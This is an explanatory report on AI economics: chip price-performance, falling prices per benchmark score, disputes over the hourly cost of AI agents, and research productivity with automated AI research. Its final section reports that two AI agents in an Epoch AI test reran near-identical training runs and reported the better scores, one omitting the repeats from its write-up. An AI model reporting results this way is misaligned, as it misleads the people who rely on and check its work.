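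Epoch AI's higher current figure, 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%), is based on the chips buyers bought. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of all AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, so each type of chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it.

This method explains why the growth came in jumps. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips accounted for 71% of spending, and performance per dollar had barely changed for over a year. Their successors, the GB200 and GB300, went on sale in the fourth quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. By the end of 2025, the two accounted for 79% of spending and offered 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, respectively. The average chip bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than the average chip bought in 2024. The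 series covers twelve quarters and one change of generation at Nvidia, so it is a weak basis for predicting the next few years.

The average also mixes different kinds of price. Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for a TPU, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit. On these prices, Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If buyers moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, the average would rise even if neither company improved anything. Trade rules can also affect the average. In early 2025, about a tenth of the spending went to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export controls. Leaving out the H20 would raise that quarter's average by 9%.

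Performance here means a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers therefore gets the same rating for both. AI developers who switch to shorter numbers gain speed, but the 49% figure excludes that gain.

### The price of a given test score

AI models pose the same problem as chips, because companies keep replacing them with better ones. Gundlach and colleagues solved it with a kind of hedonic regression that measures quality by test score. They took token prices from old copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, using the cheapest provider for each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. This produced 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 21 prices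 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software. The number of prices for the third test, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, falls in between.

For each test they fitted

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × log(odds of a correct answer) + β₂ × time

Here β₂ is the trend in price at a constant score. The main results leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, on the reasoning that a price-conscious customer would not choose it. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year.

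| Test | Cost-efficient models | 90% interval | Cost-efficient open-weight models | All models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6× | 3.8× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7–32 | too few models | 1.6× |

Prices fell more slowly when the regression included every model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers had other goals, such as faster answers or skills that these tests don't measure.

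How fast the price falls also depends on the score. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell 31× a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7× in the lowest. The researchers suggest that developers of strong models made more use of cost-saving techniques, such as training a small model on the answers of a larger one. Timing probably matters as well. The first model to reach a new level tends to be large and expensive, which leaves a lot of room for savings, while developers have already cut the price of reaching an old level many times. A customer with simple tasks has therefore seen much slower progress per dollar than the headline figure.

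### How much of the fall is due to better algorithms?

To estimate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to offer the same model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the computing. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6× a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7× on the mathematics test. The researchers then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, using an older estimate that the same computing power costs 30% less each year. At that rate, a dollar buys 1.43 times as much computing power as it did the year before. Dividing by 1.43 leaves 3.2× and 3.3×, which they round to 3× a year.

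Epoch AI derived the older hardware figure from the release prices of leading chips, including a share of the server around them. Using the current 49% instead would change the result very little, to 3.1× on both tests. If the models had run entirely on newly bought chips, the right correction would be the 91% jump between 2024 and 2025, leaving only about 2.4× for algorithms.

The estimate depends more on which models are included than on which hardware trend is used. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, which is less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. The 3× figure therefore describes only the most cost-efficient open models. It also includes gains from anything that makes a model cheaper to run, such as better training data, so it differs from algorithmic efficiency in training.

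### Price per token and price per task

Earlier estimates were often much higher. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and Epoch AI had estimated that it fell several hundredfold a year for some tasks. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures.

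The most important consideration in choosing a denominator is that a token is not a fixed amount of work, since reasoning models use far more tokens per answer. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a new model uses five times as many tokens to answer the same question, the price of the answer only halves. An index based on token prices would show five times as much progress as the customer experienced.

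The other two reasons concern the data. The earlier estimates begin in 2022 or 2023, when the market was new and prices may have been falling unusually fast, whereas Gundlach and colleagues start in April 2024. They also have almost ten times as many models per test, which matters because a trend line through only a few models can be very steep if the first one happens to be expensive.

### Progress at a fixed budget

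While the price of any given score fell, the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. To find out how much of the improvement in scores accompanied higher prices, Gundlach and colleagues reran the regression with the score as the outcome. They estimated how quickly scores rose over time, first without controlling for the price of running the test and then with that price held constant. The table shows the score these estimates imply for cost-efficient models one year after a score of 50%.

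| Test | Price free to change | Price held constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 79% | 66% |
| Mock AIME | 93% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 71% |

On the science test, holding the price constant roughly halves the trend in the log odds, from 1.30 to 0.68 a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that price matters less on the mathematics and programming tests because those subjects benefited more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Such training costs more but doesn't directly make the finished model more expensive to run.

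The evidence for the halving is weaker for the very best models. Only seven models in the sample set a new record on GPQA-Diamond, and their trend is the same with or without the correction for price. The later models among the seven also tended to be more expensive, so with this few models a regression can hardly separate the effect of price from that of time. The finding mainly applies to the cost-efficient models, for which there were 53 observations. It shows that higher scores went with higher prices, but not that spending caused the higher scores.

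### Why price is not cost

All these figures use the prices customers paid, which can change without any change in technology. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens that cost it $2 to produce. If a competitor forces it to charge $4, the price falls 2.5-fold but the cost stays the same. Such price cuts can't continue for long, because below $2 the company loses money on every sale. It may accept these losses for a while to win customers, but then the price understates the cost and may later have to rise. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models with a price of zero, which they took to be promotions, but they had no way to detect smaller subsidies.

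Companies don't necessarily pass lower costs on to customers either. Flamm describes this with a pass-through rate, the change in price for each dollar of change in cost. The rate equals one in a perfectly competitive market and can be higher or lower where a few companies dominate, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gap between price declines for closed and open models as a sign of changing competition. On GPQA-Diamond, prices for all cost-efficient models fell only 1.2 times as fast as those for the open ones, but on the mathematics test they fell 2.5 times as fast. The intervals in the data are so wide that even the larger gap could be due to chance. For GPQA-Diamond scores between 40% and 60%, however, the price of closed models dropped suddenly and that of open models didn't, which looks more like a price war than a technical advance.

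AI companies also rarely change the price of an existing model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one price change among the proprietary models in their data. As with Intel's processors after 2010, nearly all the progress comes from new products, so a matched-model index of those AI models would show almost none of it.

Even for one model at a fixed price per token, the price of a task depends on how long the user lets the model reason. Researchers therefore counted versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 with different reasoning settings as separate models. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

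## What an hour of work by an AI agent costs: two readings of the same data

METR's trend in time horizons leaves out the cost of running each model on its tasks. If horizons lengthened partly because of higher spending, the trend would rise faster than the horizons customers could afford to use. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that this was probably happening. A March 2026 reply on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, also used METR's data and found no sign of it.

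Ord measures hourly cost, which is the cost of running a model on a task as long as its 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon. If a model costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes. When the horizon and the cost per task both triple each year, the hourly cost stays constant. It rises only if the cost per task grows faster than the horizon.

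In an interview recorded in September 2025 and published as episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026), METR's David Rein said that cost was not METR's main concern because agents were still much cheaper than people. He expected very long tasks to become expensive, however.

### Reading hourly costs off METR's chart

Ord first asked METR for its spending on each model, but those totals were unsuitable. METR wants the best performance a model can reach at any price, so it lets models run until they stop improving and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. Ord instead used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that shows the time horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending per task. METR ran each model with one large budget, then counted every attempt that hadn't finished by a given cost as a failure at that cost.

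Both axes are logarithmic, with cost c running across and the time horizon h running up. An hourly cost r means that h = c/r, so

log h = log c − log r

Each hourly cost is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper rates lie further to the left. Ord drew the leftmost line that still touched a model's curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot, where the model's hourly cost is lowest. There, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by 1%. Beyond that point, each further 1% of spending lengthens it by less. Ord placed the saturation point where the curve's slope has fallen to 0.1, so that spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that this threshold is arbitrary, but some cutoff is needed because METR continued some runs much further than others.

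| Model | Hourly cost at a cheaper point | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, at 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | $13, at 45 minutes | $120, at 2 hours |
| Grok 4 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13, where its plateau begins |

On the same chart, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour almost regardless of the task's length, while GPT-5's hourly rate rises steeply as tasks get longer. Its two entries in the table imply a budget of about $10 per task for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one. The additional hour and a quarter cost about $184 per hour, well above the engineer's rate, although the average over the full two hours was about $120, the same as the engineer's.

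Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and predicted that practical use of agents would lag further and further behind METR's trend.

The evidence that hourly costs have risen over time is indirect. Ord compared a handful of models but didn't plot their hourly costs against release dates or calculate a correlation, and listed both as work still to do. Some curves also turn sharply upwards at the end because some models don't submit an answer until the budget has almost run out. Ord was most suspicious of the prices, because METR appeared to have estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive OpenAI model. The true figures might be several times lower. In a later discussion of the essay,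 Ord said the data were enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

A second METR chart avoids the problem with prices by counting tokens instead of dollars. Ord found that models with longer horizons also used more tokens, though the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest was smaller than on the dollar chart. But total token use would also rise if longer tasks required more work.

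### Cost as a share of human cost

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a February 2026 post from Redwood Research, makes that distinction. A person also charges more for a longer task. If an agent's horizon grows from one hour to four and its bill grows from $3 to $12, its cost relative to a person hasn't changed, and the same improvement could happen again without making agents uncompetitive. If the bill grows to $120, part of the gain came from using up the agent's price advantage, which can happen only once. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 was repeatable, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data.

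Ord responded that the early parts of METR's curves looked even better than this. Judging by eye, Ord thought the horizon on some of them grew at least five times as fast as spending, in percentage terms. But Ord noted that a model can be better than another at every budget and still have a more expensive sweet spot, both per task and per hour, and was unsure what to make of that.

The March reply tested the idea on METR's data. For each model, it took the successful attempts at tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon, and divided the cost of each attempt by the cost of having a person do the same task. The median ratio was about 3% for recent leading models, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Using a narrower or wider range of task lengths didn't change the result.

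Even at a constant 3%, the cost of a task at the horizon grows as fast as the horizon does, which is 6.9× a year at METR's rate since 2023. Both sides can therefore accept that the most demanding tasks are getting exponentially more expensive, but they disagree about whether the cost is growing faster than the amount of work.

The reply also calculated how long a task can be if the agent has to complete it cheaply. For a task that takes a person time t, it multiplied two fitted curves:

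P(success within the cap) = P(success) × P(cost is below the cap, given success)

The affordable time horizon is the length of the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. Among models released after 2024, it doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of human cost. Doubling every 3.0 months means 16× growth per year, while doubling every 3.3 months means 12×, so small differences between the caps are larger than they look. At 80% reliability, the doubling time was 2.8 to 3.1 months.

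The caps are proportional to human cost. At $120 an hour, the tightest cap, one thirty-second, allows $3.75 for a one-hour task and $30 for an eight-hour task. The result therefore shows fast progress at a fixed share of human cost, not at a fixed number of dollars. The tighter caps also excluded some models, so the lines for different caps are fitted to slightly different sets of models. Still, if rising cost ratios had driven the trend, the tightest cap should have slowed it noticeably.

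### Three prices for GPT-5

Ord's figures imply a budget of $240 per task for GPT-5 to reach a two-hour horizon. The March reply reconstructed the same kind of curve from newer METR data and found that somewhat over $10 was enough for a horizon of one to two hours. But the median cost of GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of that length was $1.29.

The gap between $10 and $1.29 comes from how METR calculates a horizon. METR fits one curve to tasks of all lengths, so successes on four-hour and eight-hour tasks help determine where the curve crosses 50%. A budget cap turns the expensive successes into failures, which lowers the horizon.

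Suppose an agent always spends $1 for each hour of human work, and METR gives equal weight to five task lengths.

| Human time | Agent's cost | Success rate without a cap | Success rate with a $2 cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | $0.50 | 85% | 85% |
| 1 hour | $1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 hours | $2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | $4 | 30% | 0% |
| 8 hours | $8 | 15% | 0% |

Without a cap, the agent's horizon is two hours. A $2 cap doesn't change its results on tasks of up to two hours, but the refitted curve crosses 50% at about 1.4 hours. The horizon returns to two hours only when the cap rises to $8. Ord's method would divide $8 by two hours and give an hourly cost of $4, four times what the agent spends per hour on any task.

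Once the budget passes $10, most of the increase in GPT-5's horizon comes from successes on tasks of four to sixteen hours. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. On the newer data, the method gave hourly costs of $5 to $59 for different models, 9 to 64 times the median costs of successful attempts near each model's horizon. An error that varies this much between models could create or hide a trend across them.

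The method of division can't explain the larger gap, from $240 to about $10, because both figures are budgets for a horizon of about two hours. Much of the gap must come from using GPT-5's own prices instead of o1's, and the rest may come from the newer tasks and runs. This matters for Ord's trend because o3 and GPT-5 were the expensive models with long horizons. If METR overestimated their costs, that alone could make hourly costs seem to rise with the horizon.

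The newer prices are also estimates. For most runs, METR's data give only the total number of tokens, so the reply assumed that half were read by the model and half were written by it, which cost more. It took prices from OpenRouter, which resells access to models and charged twice Anthropic's own rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Companies also give discounts when a model rereads the same text, a complication Rein had mentioned in the AXRP interview. A check against a few runs with known costs suggested that the approximation was reasonable. METR also ran different models with different supporting software, which affects token use, but that would have to change costs manyfold to hide a strong trend.

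### The cost of failed attempts

A customer pays for failures too. At a 50% success rate, there is one failure for every success, so the spending per success is the cost of a successful attempt plus the cost of a failed one. If the two cost the same, the customer pays twice the cost of a successful attempt. If a failure costs five times as much as a success, because the agent keeps trying until it runs out of budget, the customer pays six times the cost of a successful attempt.

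Looking only at successes also changes which tasks are in the sample. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, about two-thirds of its successes came from tasks it always solved. The median cost of a success therefore mostly reflects the tasks the agent is best at. In the March reply, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. The reply's author attributes this to the same effect: the few long tasks that models complete tend to be the cheap ones.

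The reply includes two checks for this problem. Adding the failed attempts near each model's horizon raised the median cost ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failures are also expensive, but hardly changed it for most other models. At the 80% horizon, where most attempts succeed and the selection is weaker, the models still cost much less than humans. Neither check showed an upward trend in the ratio, so leaving failures out of the 3% figure probably doesn't hide a rising cost.

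But even with failures included, a median doesn't show what a customer pays per success, because a few very expensive failures can make up most of the total bill without changing the median. A failed attempt also doesn't show how much more the agent would have needed to spend to succeed, or whether any amount would have been enough. For the third of tasks that GPT-5 always failed, paying for more attempts would probably have achieved little.

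Failure matters more to the customer than the price of tokens. Suppose a company tries an agent on every task at its horizon, at 3% of human cost per attempt, and pays a person to redo the half that fail. The total is 53% of the original cost, plus the cost of finding out which attempts failed. Even if the agent were free, the total would be 50%. Using the agent this way loses money only if an attempt and the check on it together cost more than half as much as a person. By the reply's estimates, an attempt by a recent model costs far less than half as much as a person, even if the true cost is several times the estimate.

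If a new model did cost more than a person, it might not do so for long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes this point about a related argument by Ord, noting that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. o3's price of $350 an hour would have had to fall by a factor of 2.9 to match the $120 engineer. That would take about eight months at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured on science questions, where prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. Prices for long agent tasks may fall at a different rate. Ord's prediction that the lag will keep growing also requires the initial premium to keep increasing.

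### Giving agents and people the same budget

METR cut off the runs in its GPT-5 chart after the fact, so the chart doesn't show the least a model could spend to reach a given horizon. An agent told it had only $5 might have worked differently. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to set several budgets in advance, tell the agent about them, and record the full cost of every attempt, including failures. They would also need to use the same supporting software for models released at different times and include the cost of checking the results.

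More spending might also reveal abilities that current tests miss. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr), a post by METR staff, points to tests where agents spend a few dollars on problems that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour. On METR's machine-learning research tasks, scores kept rising as agents made more attempts, although a single long attempt usually levelled off. Agents can pick their best attempt on those tasks because they can see their scores as they work. The low cost ratios in the March reply may partly reflect budgets too small to show what the models could do.

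In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that does compare people and agents at equal budgets. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. Unlike the other estimates, this measure includes the cost of computation for experiments.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then gave agents a version that people had already heavily optimized and that trained in 85.56 seconds. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains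 of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so an hourly rate based on tokens would have left out most of the expense. METR thinks that its setup wasted experiments, but also that cheaper experiments would have changed the expenditure horizons little, because the agents had largely stopped finding improvements. This supports Ord's view that agents' returns diminish faster than people's. It is weaker evidence about whether the problem is getting worse, since in this small test the newer models could usefully spend more than the older ones.

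## Progress per researcher

Economists were measuring progress per researcher long before AI companies began giving research work to their own models. They call this measure research productivity and define it as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. In the best-known example, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

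### Counting researchers by their budgets

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues based the numerator on the number of transistors on a chip, which they assumed doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014. They state this growth as 35% a year, a continuous rate (log 2 / 2, using natural logarithms) equivalent to a 41% rise from one year to the next. Because the assumed growth rate is constant, the whole fall in research productivity comes from the denominator.

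For its denominator, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divides the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of "effective researchers", or how many graduates the industry could have hired if it had spent its whole research budget on salaries. A company with a research budget of $100 million has 2,000 effective researchers when graduates earn $50,000, even if it employs only 800 people and spends the rest on equipment. It still has 2,000 if its budget and graduate pay both double.

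Progress per researcher is therefore partly a dollar measure. Bloom and colleagues chose it because it counts equipment as well as people, and gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. They didn't divide by inflation-adjusted spending alone because researchers' wages rise as an economy grows, so progress per dollar would fall even if each researcher achieved as much as before.

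It is harder to decide whose budgets to include, because a company such as Samsung does research on much besides processors.

| Research spending included | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 18-fold |
| Each firm's spending scaled by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold |
| Conglomerates and newer memory-chip makers at half weight | 26-fold |
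| Intel alone, scaled by its patents | 347-fold |

Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its figure mostly reflects one small company becoming very large. The industry total could also overstate the growth in research effort if the data leave out some research from the 1970s. Bloom and colleagues tried to limit this error by including firms that have since declined, such as Fairchild.

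### Constant per year, falling per researcher

With A for the number of transistors on a chip and S for effective researchers, the definition is

research productivity = (growth rate of A) / S

Many models of economic growth assume that this ratio is constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers sustain exponential growth forever. In the chip data, S rose 18-fold while the growth rate of A stayed at 35%. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The same data plotted against time on a logarithmic scale form the straight line of Moore's law, with no sign of a decline.

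Bloom and colleagues also consider an equation in which progress gets harder as a technology advances:

growth rate of A = α × S / A^β

Here α is a constant, and β determines how quickly further growth gets harder. For chips, β is about 0.2, the 7% yearly decline in research productivity divided by the 35% growth rate. Each doubling of the transistor count raised the effort needed to keep up the pace by about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). Over the 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014, this compounds to roughly a factor of 20, close to the measured 18.

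The β of 0.2 for chips is the lowest positive value in Bloom and colleagues' case studies. Research productivity fell more slowly in the US economy as a whole, by 5.3% a year, but β is 3.4 there because the economy's productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year. Each step in chip technology made the next only slightly harder, but the industry took a great many steps. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew so fast that companies found it worthwhile to keep increasing their research.

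That increase therefore caused part of the fall in progress per researcher. The equation implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, research productivity would have fallen only fourfold by 2014. But the number of transistors would have risen about a thousandfold, instead of three-million-fold, and its growth would have slowed to about 9% a year.

The record looks better still under a third ratio, the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, r, and here it is 35/6.8, or about 5. The number of transistors therefore doubled about five times for every doubling of effort. Research productivity falls whenever constant growth requires more researchers, even when r is far above 1.

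### Which kind of progress to count

The fall in research productivity depends on measuring progress in percentages. If the numerator were the number of transistors added each year, progress per effective researcher would have risen about 165,000-fold. A book published by the OECD illustrates the issue with crop yields. If constant research effort adds the same absolute amount to yields every year, their growth rate may still fall from 1.5% to 1.0%.

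What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* replies that growth models already allow for constant absolute gains. These models assume that a fixed amount of real research resources, including equipment and accumulated knowledge, produces a fixed number of improvements. Those resources get better as the economy grows, so a team of constant size should still achieve constant percentage growth. The data contradict that prediction. The objection is stronger for crops than for chips, since 2,000 transistors made up nearly a whole processor in 1971 but would be a trivial addition today.

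Research can also have aims that the numerator doesn't measure, such as chips that use less energy. But research productivity in chips could have stayed constant only if the share of research aimed at adding transistors had fallen from 100% to about 5%. According to the newsletter, such a large shift is implausible.

Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* accepts the decline but objects to treating it as a failure. It argues that ideas naturally get harder to find, and that the figures are not evidence that researchers or institutions have got worse. The equation with β fits this view, because in it constant growth goes with steadily rising effort, and growth slows if effort stops rising.

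### Disputes about the cause

Research productivity may be falling for reasons other than good ideas running out. Bloom and colleagues mention two: companies may be doing more research merely to defend their market position, or governments may be funding too little basic science.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) measured ideas separately from growth by following the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth in labour productivity stayed fairly steady. The growth that patents did not account for declined. They conclude that firms' innovative efforts contribute as much to growth as they did four decades ago. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

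This challenges the explanation for the wider economy more than the result for chips. Besides ideas, growth in a firm's sales or productivity depends on customers and competitors, which don't affect a transistor count. Patents are also an uncertain measure of ideas, because one may protect a breakthrough and another a trivial change.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) raises a more basic statistical objection. It tested whether measured research input affects national productivity at all and called the evidence "remarkably weak". If the number of researchers doesn't drive progress, progress per researcher reveals little about how hard ideas are to find. The paper also warns that dividing one growth rate by another, as was done to get the figure of 5 for chips, can overstate the returns to research, and probably did so substantially for computer chess.

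### Returns to research in machine learning

Machine learning shows the same pattern as chips over a much shorter period. According to What's New Under the Sun, a 2020 master's thesis by Besiroglu compared the number of people publishing papers in each area with progress on standard tests, including 56 measures for computer vision. The number of computer vision researchers grew about tenfold, but progress did not speed up, so the improvement per researcher fell. The results for language processing were similar.

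Later work mostly estimates r, because r indicates what might happen if AI systems took over the research. It uses a slightly more general equation:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ / A^β

In this case, A is the quality of the software, usually its algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ is below 1 if additional researchers duplicate each other's work. The ratio r is λ/β. If AI systems do all the research and better software lets a company run proportionally more of them, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1.

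The estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Estimating Idea Production* had its best data for computer chess, where it estimated r at 0.825. The table shows that paper's 90% intervals for other kinds of software, and one for language models from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Field | 90% interval for r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 |
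| Reinforcement learning | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | 0.25–3.10 |
| Language models | 1.07–3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. They measured research effort by the number of papers in each field, which leaves out work from neighbouring fields. For example, language model researchers borrowed residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had no year-by-year record of software quality, so they assumed that it improved at a constant rate.

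### People and computation together

Paper counts also ignore the computation that AI researchers need to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computation grew about 3.7× a year and its staff 2.3×, while language-model algorithms became about 3× more efficient each year. As continuous rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. The returns to research are then

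r = g_A / (ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_L)

where g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of software efficiency, computation and staff, and ε is the elasticity of research input with respect to computation. In a competitive market, ε should equal computation's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill guess is about two-thirds.

These numbers give an r of 0.96. With staff as the only input, r would be 1.3, and with computation alone, 0.85. The choice of denominator is therefore enough to move r from above the threshold to below it. The estimate of 0.96 might be higher if the inputs included academic research, which OpenAI draws on and which has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies.

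If AI systems replaced human researchers but experimental computation stayed fixed, progress might not speed up even with r above 1. If the two inputs combine with constant elasticities, (1 − ε) × r must exceed 1. With ε at two-thirds, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. With the elasticity of 0.2 that Douglas and Verstyuk inferred for research organisations in general, they fall to between about 1.0 and 1.5. If experimental computation alone drove better algorithms, ε would be 1 and extra researchers would achieve nothing.

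The two inputs may also be harder to substitute for each other than constant elasticities allow. Economists describe this with the formula

F = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here F is research input, K is computation, L is labour, a is the weight on computation, and a negative ρ means neither input can fully replace the other. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, an unlimited supply of researchers could raise F to at most 32 times its starting level if computation stayed fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the resulting speedup in software progress at about 30 times. It also quotes Epoch AI as saying there is no good estimate of the parameter that determines this limit.

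Past data can hardly settle the question because AI companies increased both inputs at once. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Only a few companies could afford to repeat such tests at the scale of the largest training runs.

### When AI systems do part of the research

A researcher in 2026 does not represent the same amount of effort as a researcher in 2023. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. At OpenAI, tokens generated per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the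 smaller Luna model*.

Suppose an AI company employs 1,000 researchers at $500,000 each and spends another $500 million on experiments. The next year it keeps the same researchers and experiment budget and spends an additional $1 billion on AI agents, which produce as many tokens as an AI system would need to do the work of 99,000 people. Its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as before.

| Measure of research effort | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change in research productivity |
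| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 1,000 | 1,000 | +50% |
| Effective researchers (spending divided by salary) | 2,000 | 4,000 | −25% |
| Employees plus AI agents | 1,000 | 100,000 | −98.5% |

When AI agents do some of the research, dividing progress by the number of employees credits the agents' work to the people. Effective researchers, as Bloom and colleagues define them, include agents according to what they cost. That measure still works, but it becomes even more a measure of spending. Counting agents as people requires an estimate of how many tokens equal one researcher's work, and the result depends almost entirely on that estimate.

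Chan and colleagues calculate such a rate to estimate how many AI researchers a leading company could run if AI reached expert level. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and in one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computation to run than current ones. Because doubling the available computation would double the number of researchers, the estimate is effectively a measure of inference compute.

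Tokens can be a poor guide to research output, as Epoch AI found when it tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. It gave two models that had never seen the paper, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a method that beat a strong existing one. The models had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results.

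Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% when the methods were compared after similar running times, because it slowed training. Sol also seemed to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary slightly by chance, and reported the better scores. Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

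People had to check every result to find out how little the agents had achieved, so the agents created work for them. Counting the agents as researchers would add their effort to the denominator but miss the extra work they created for human researchers.

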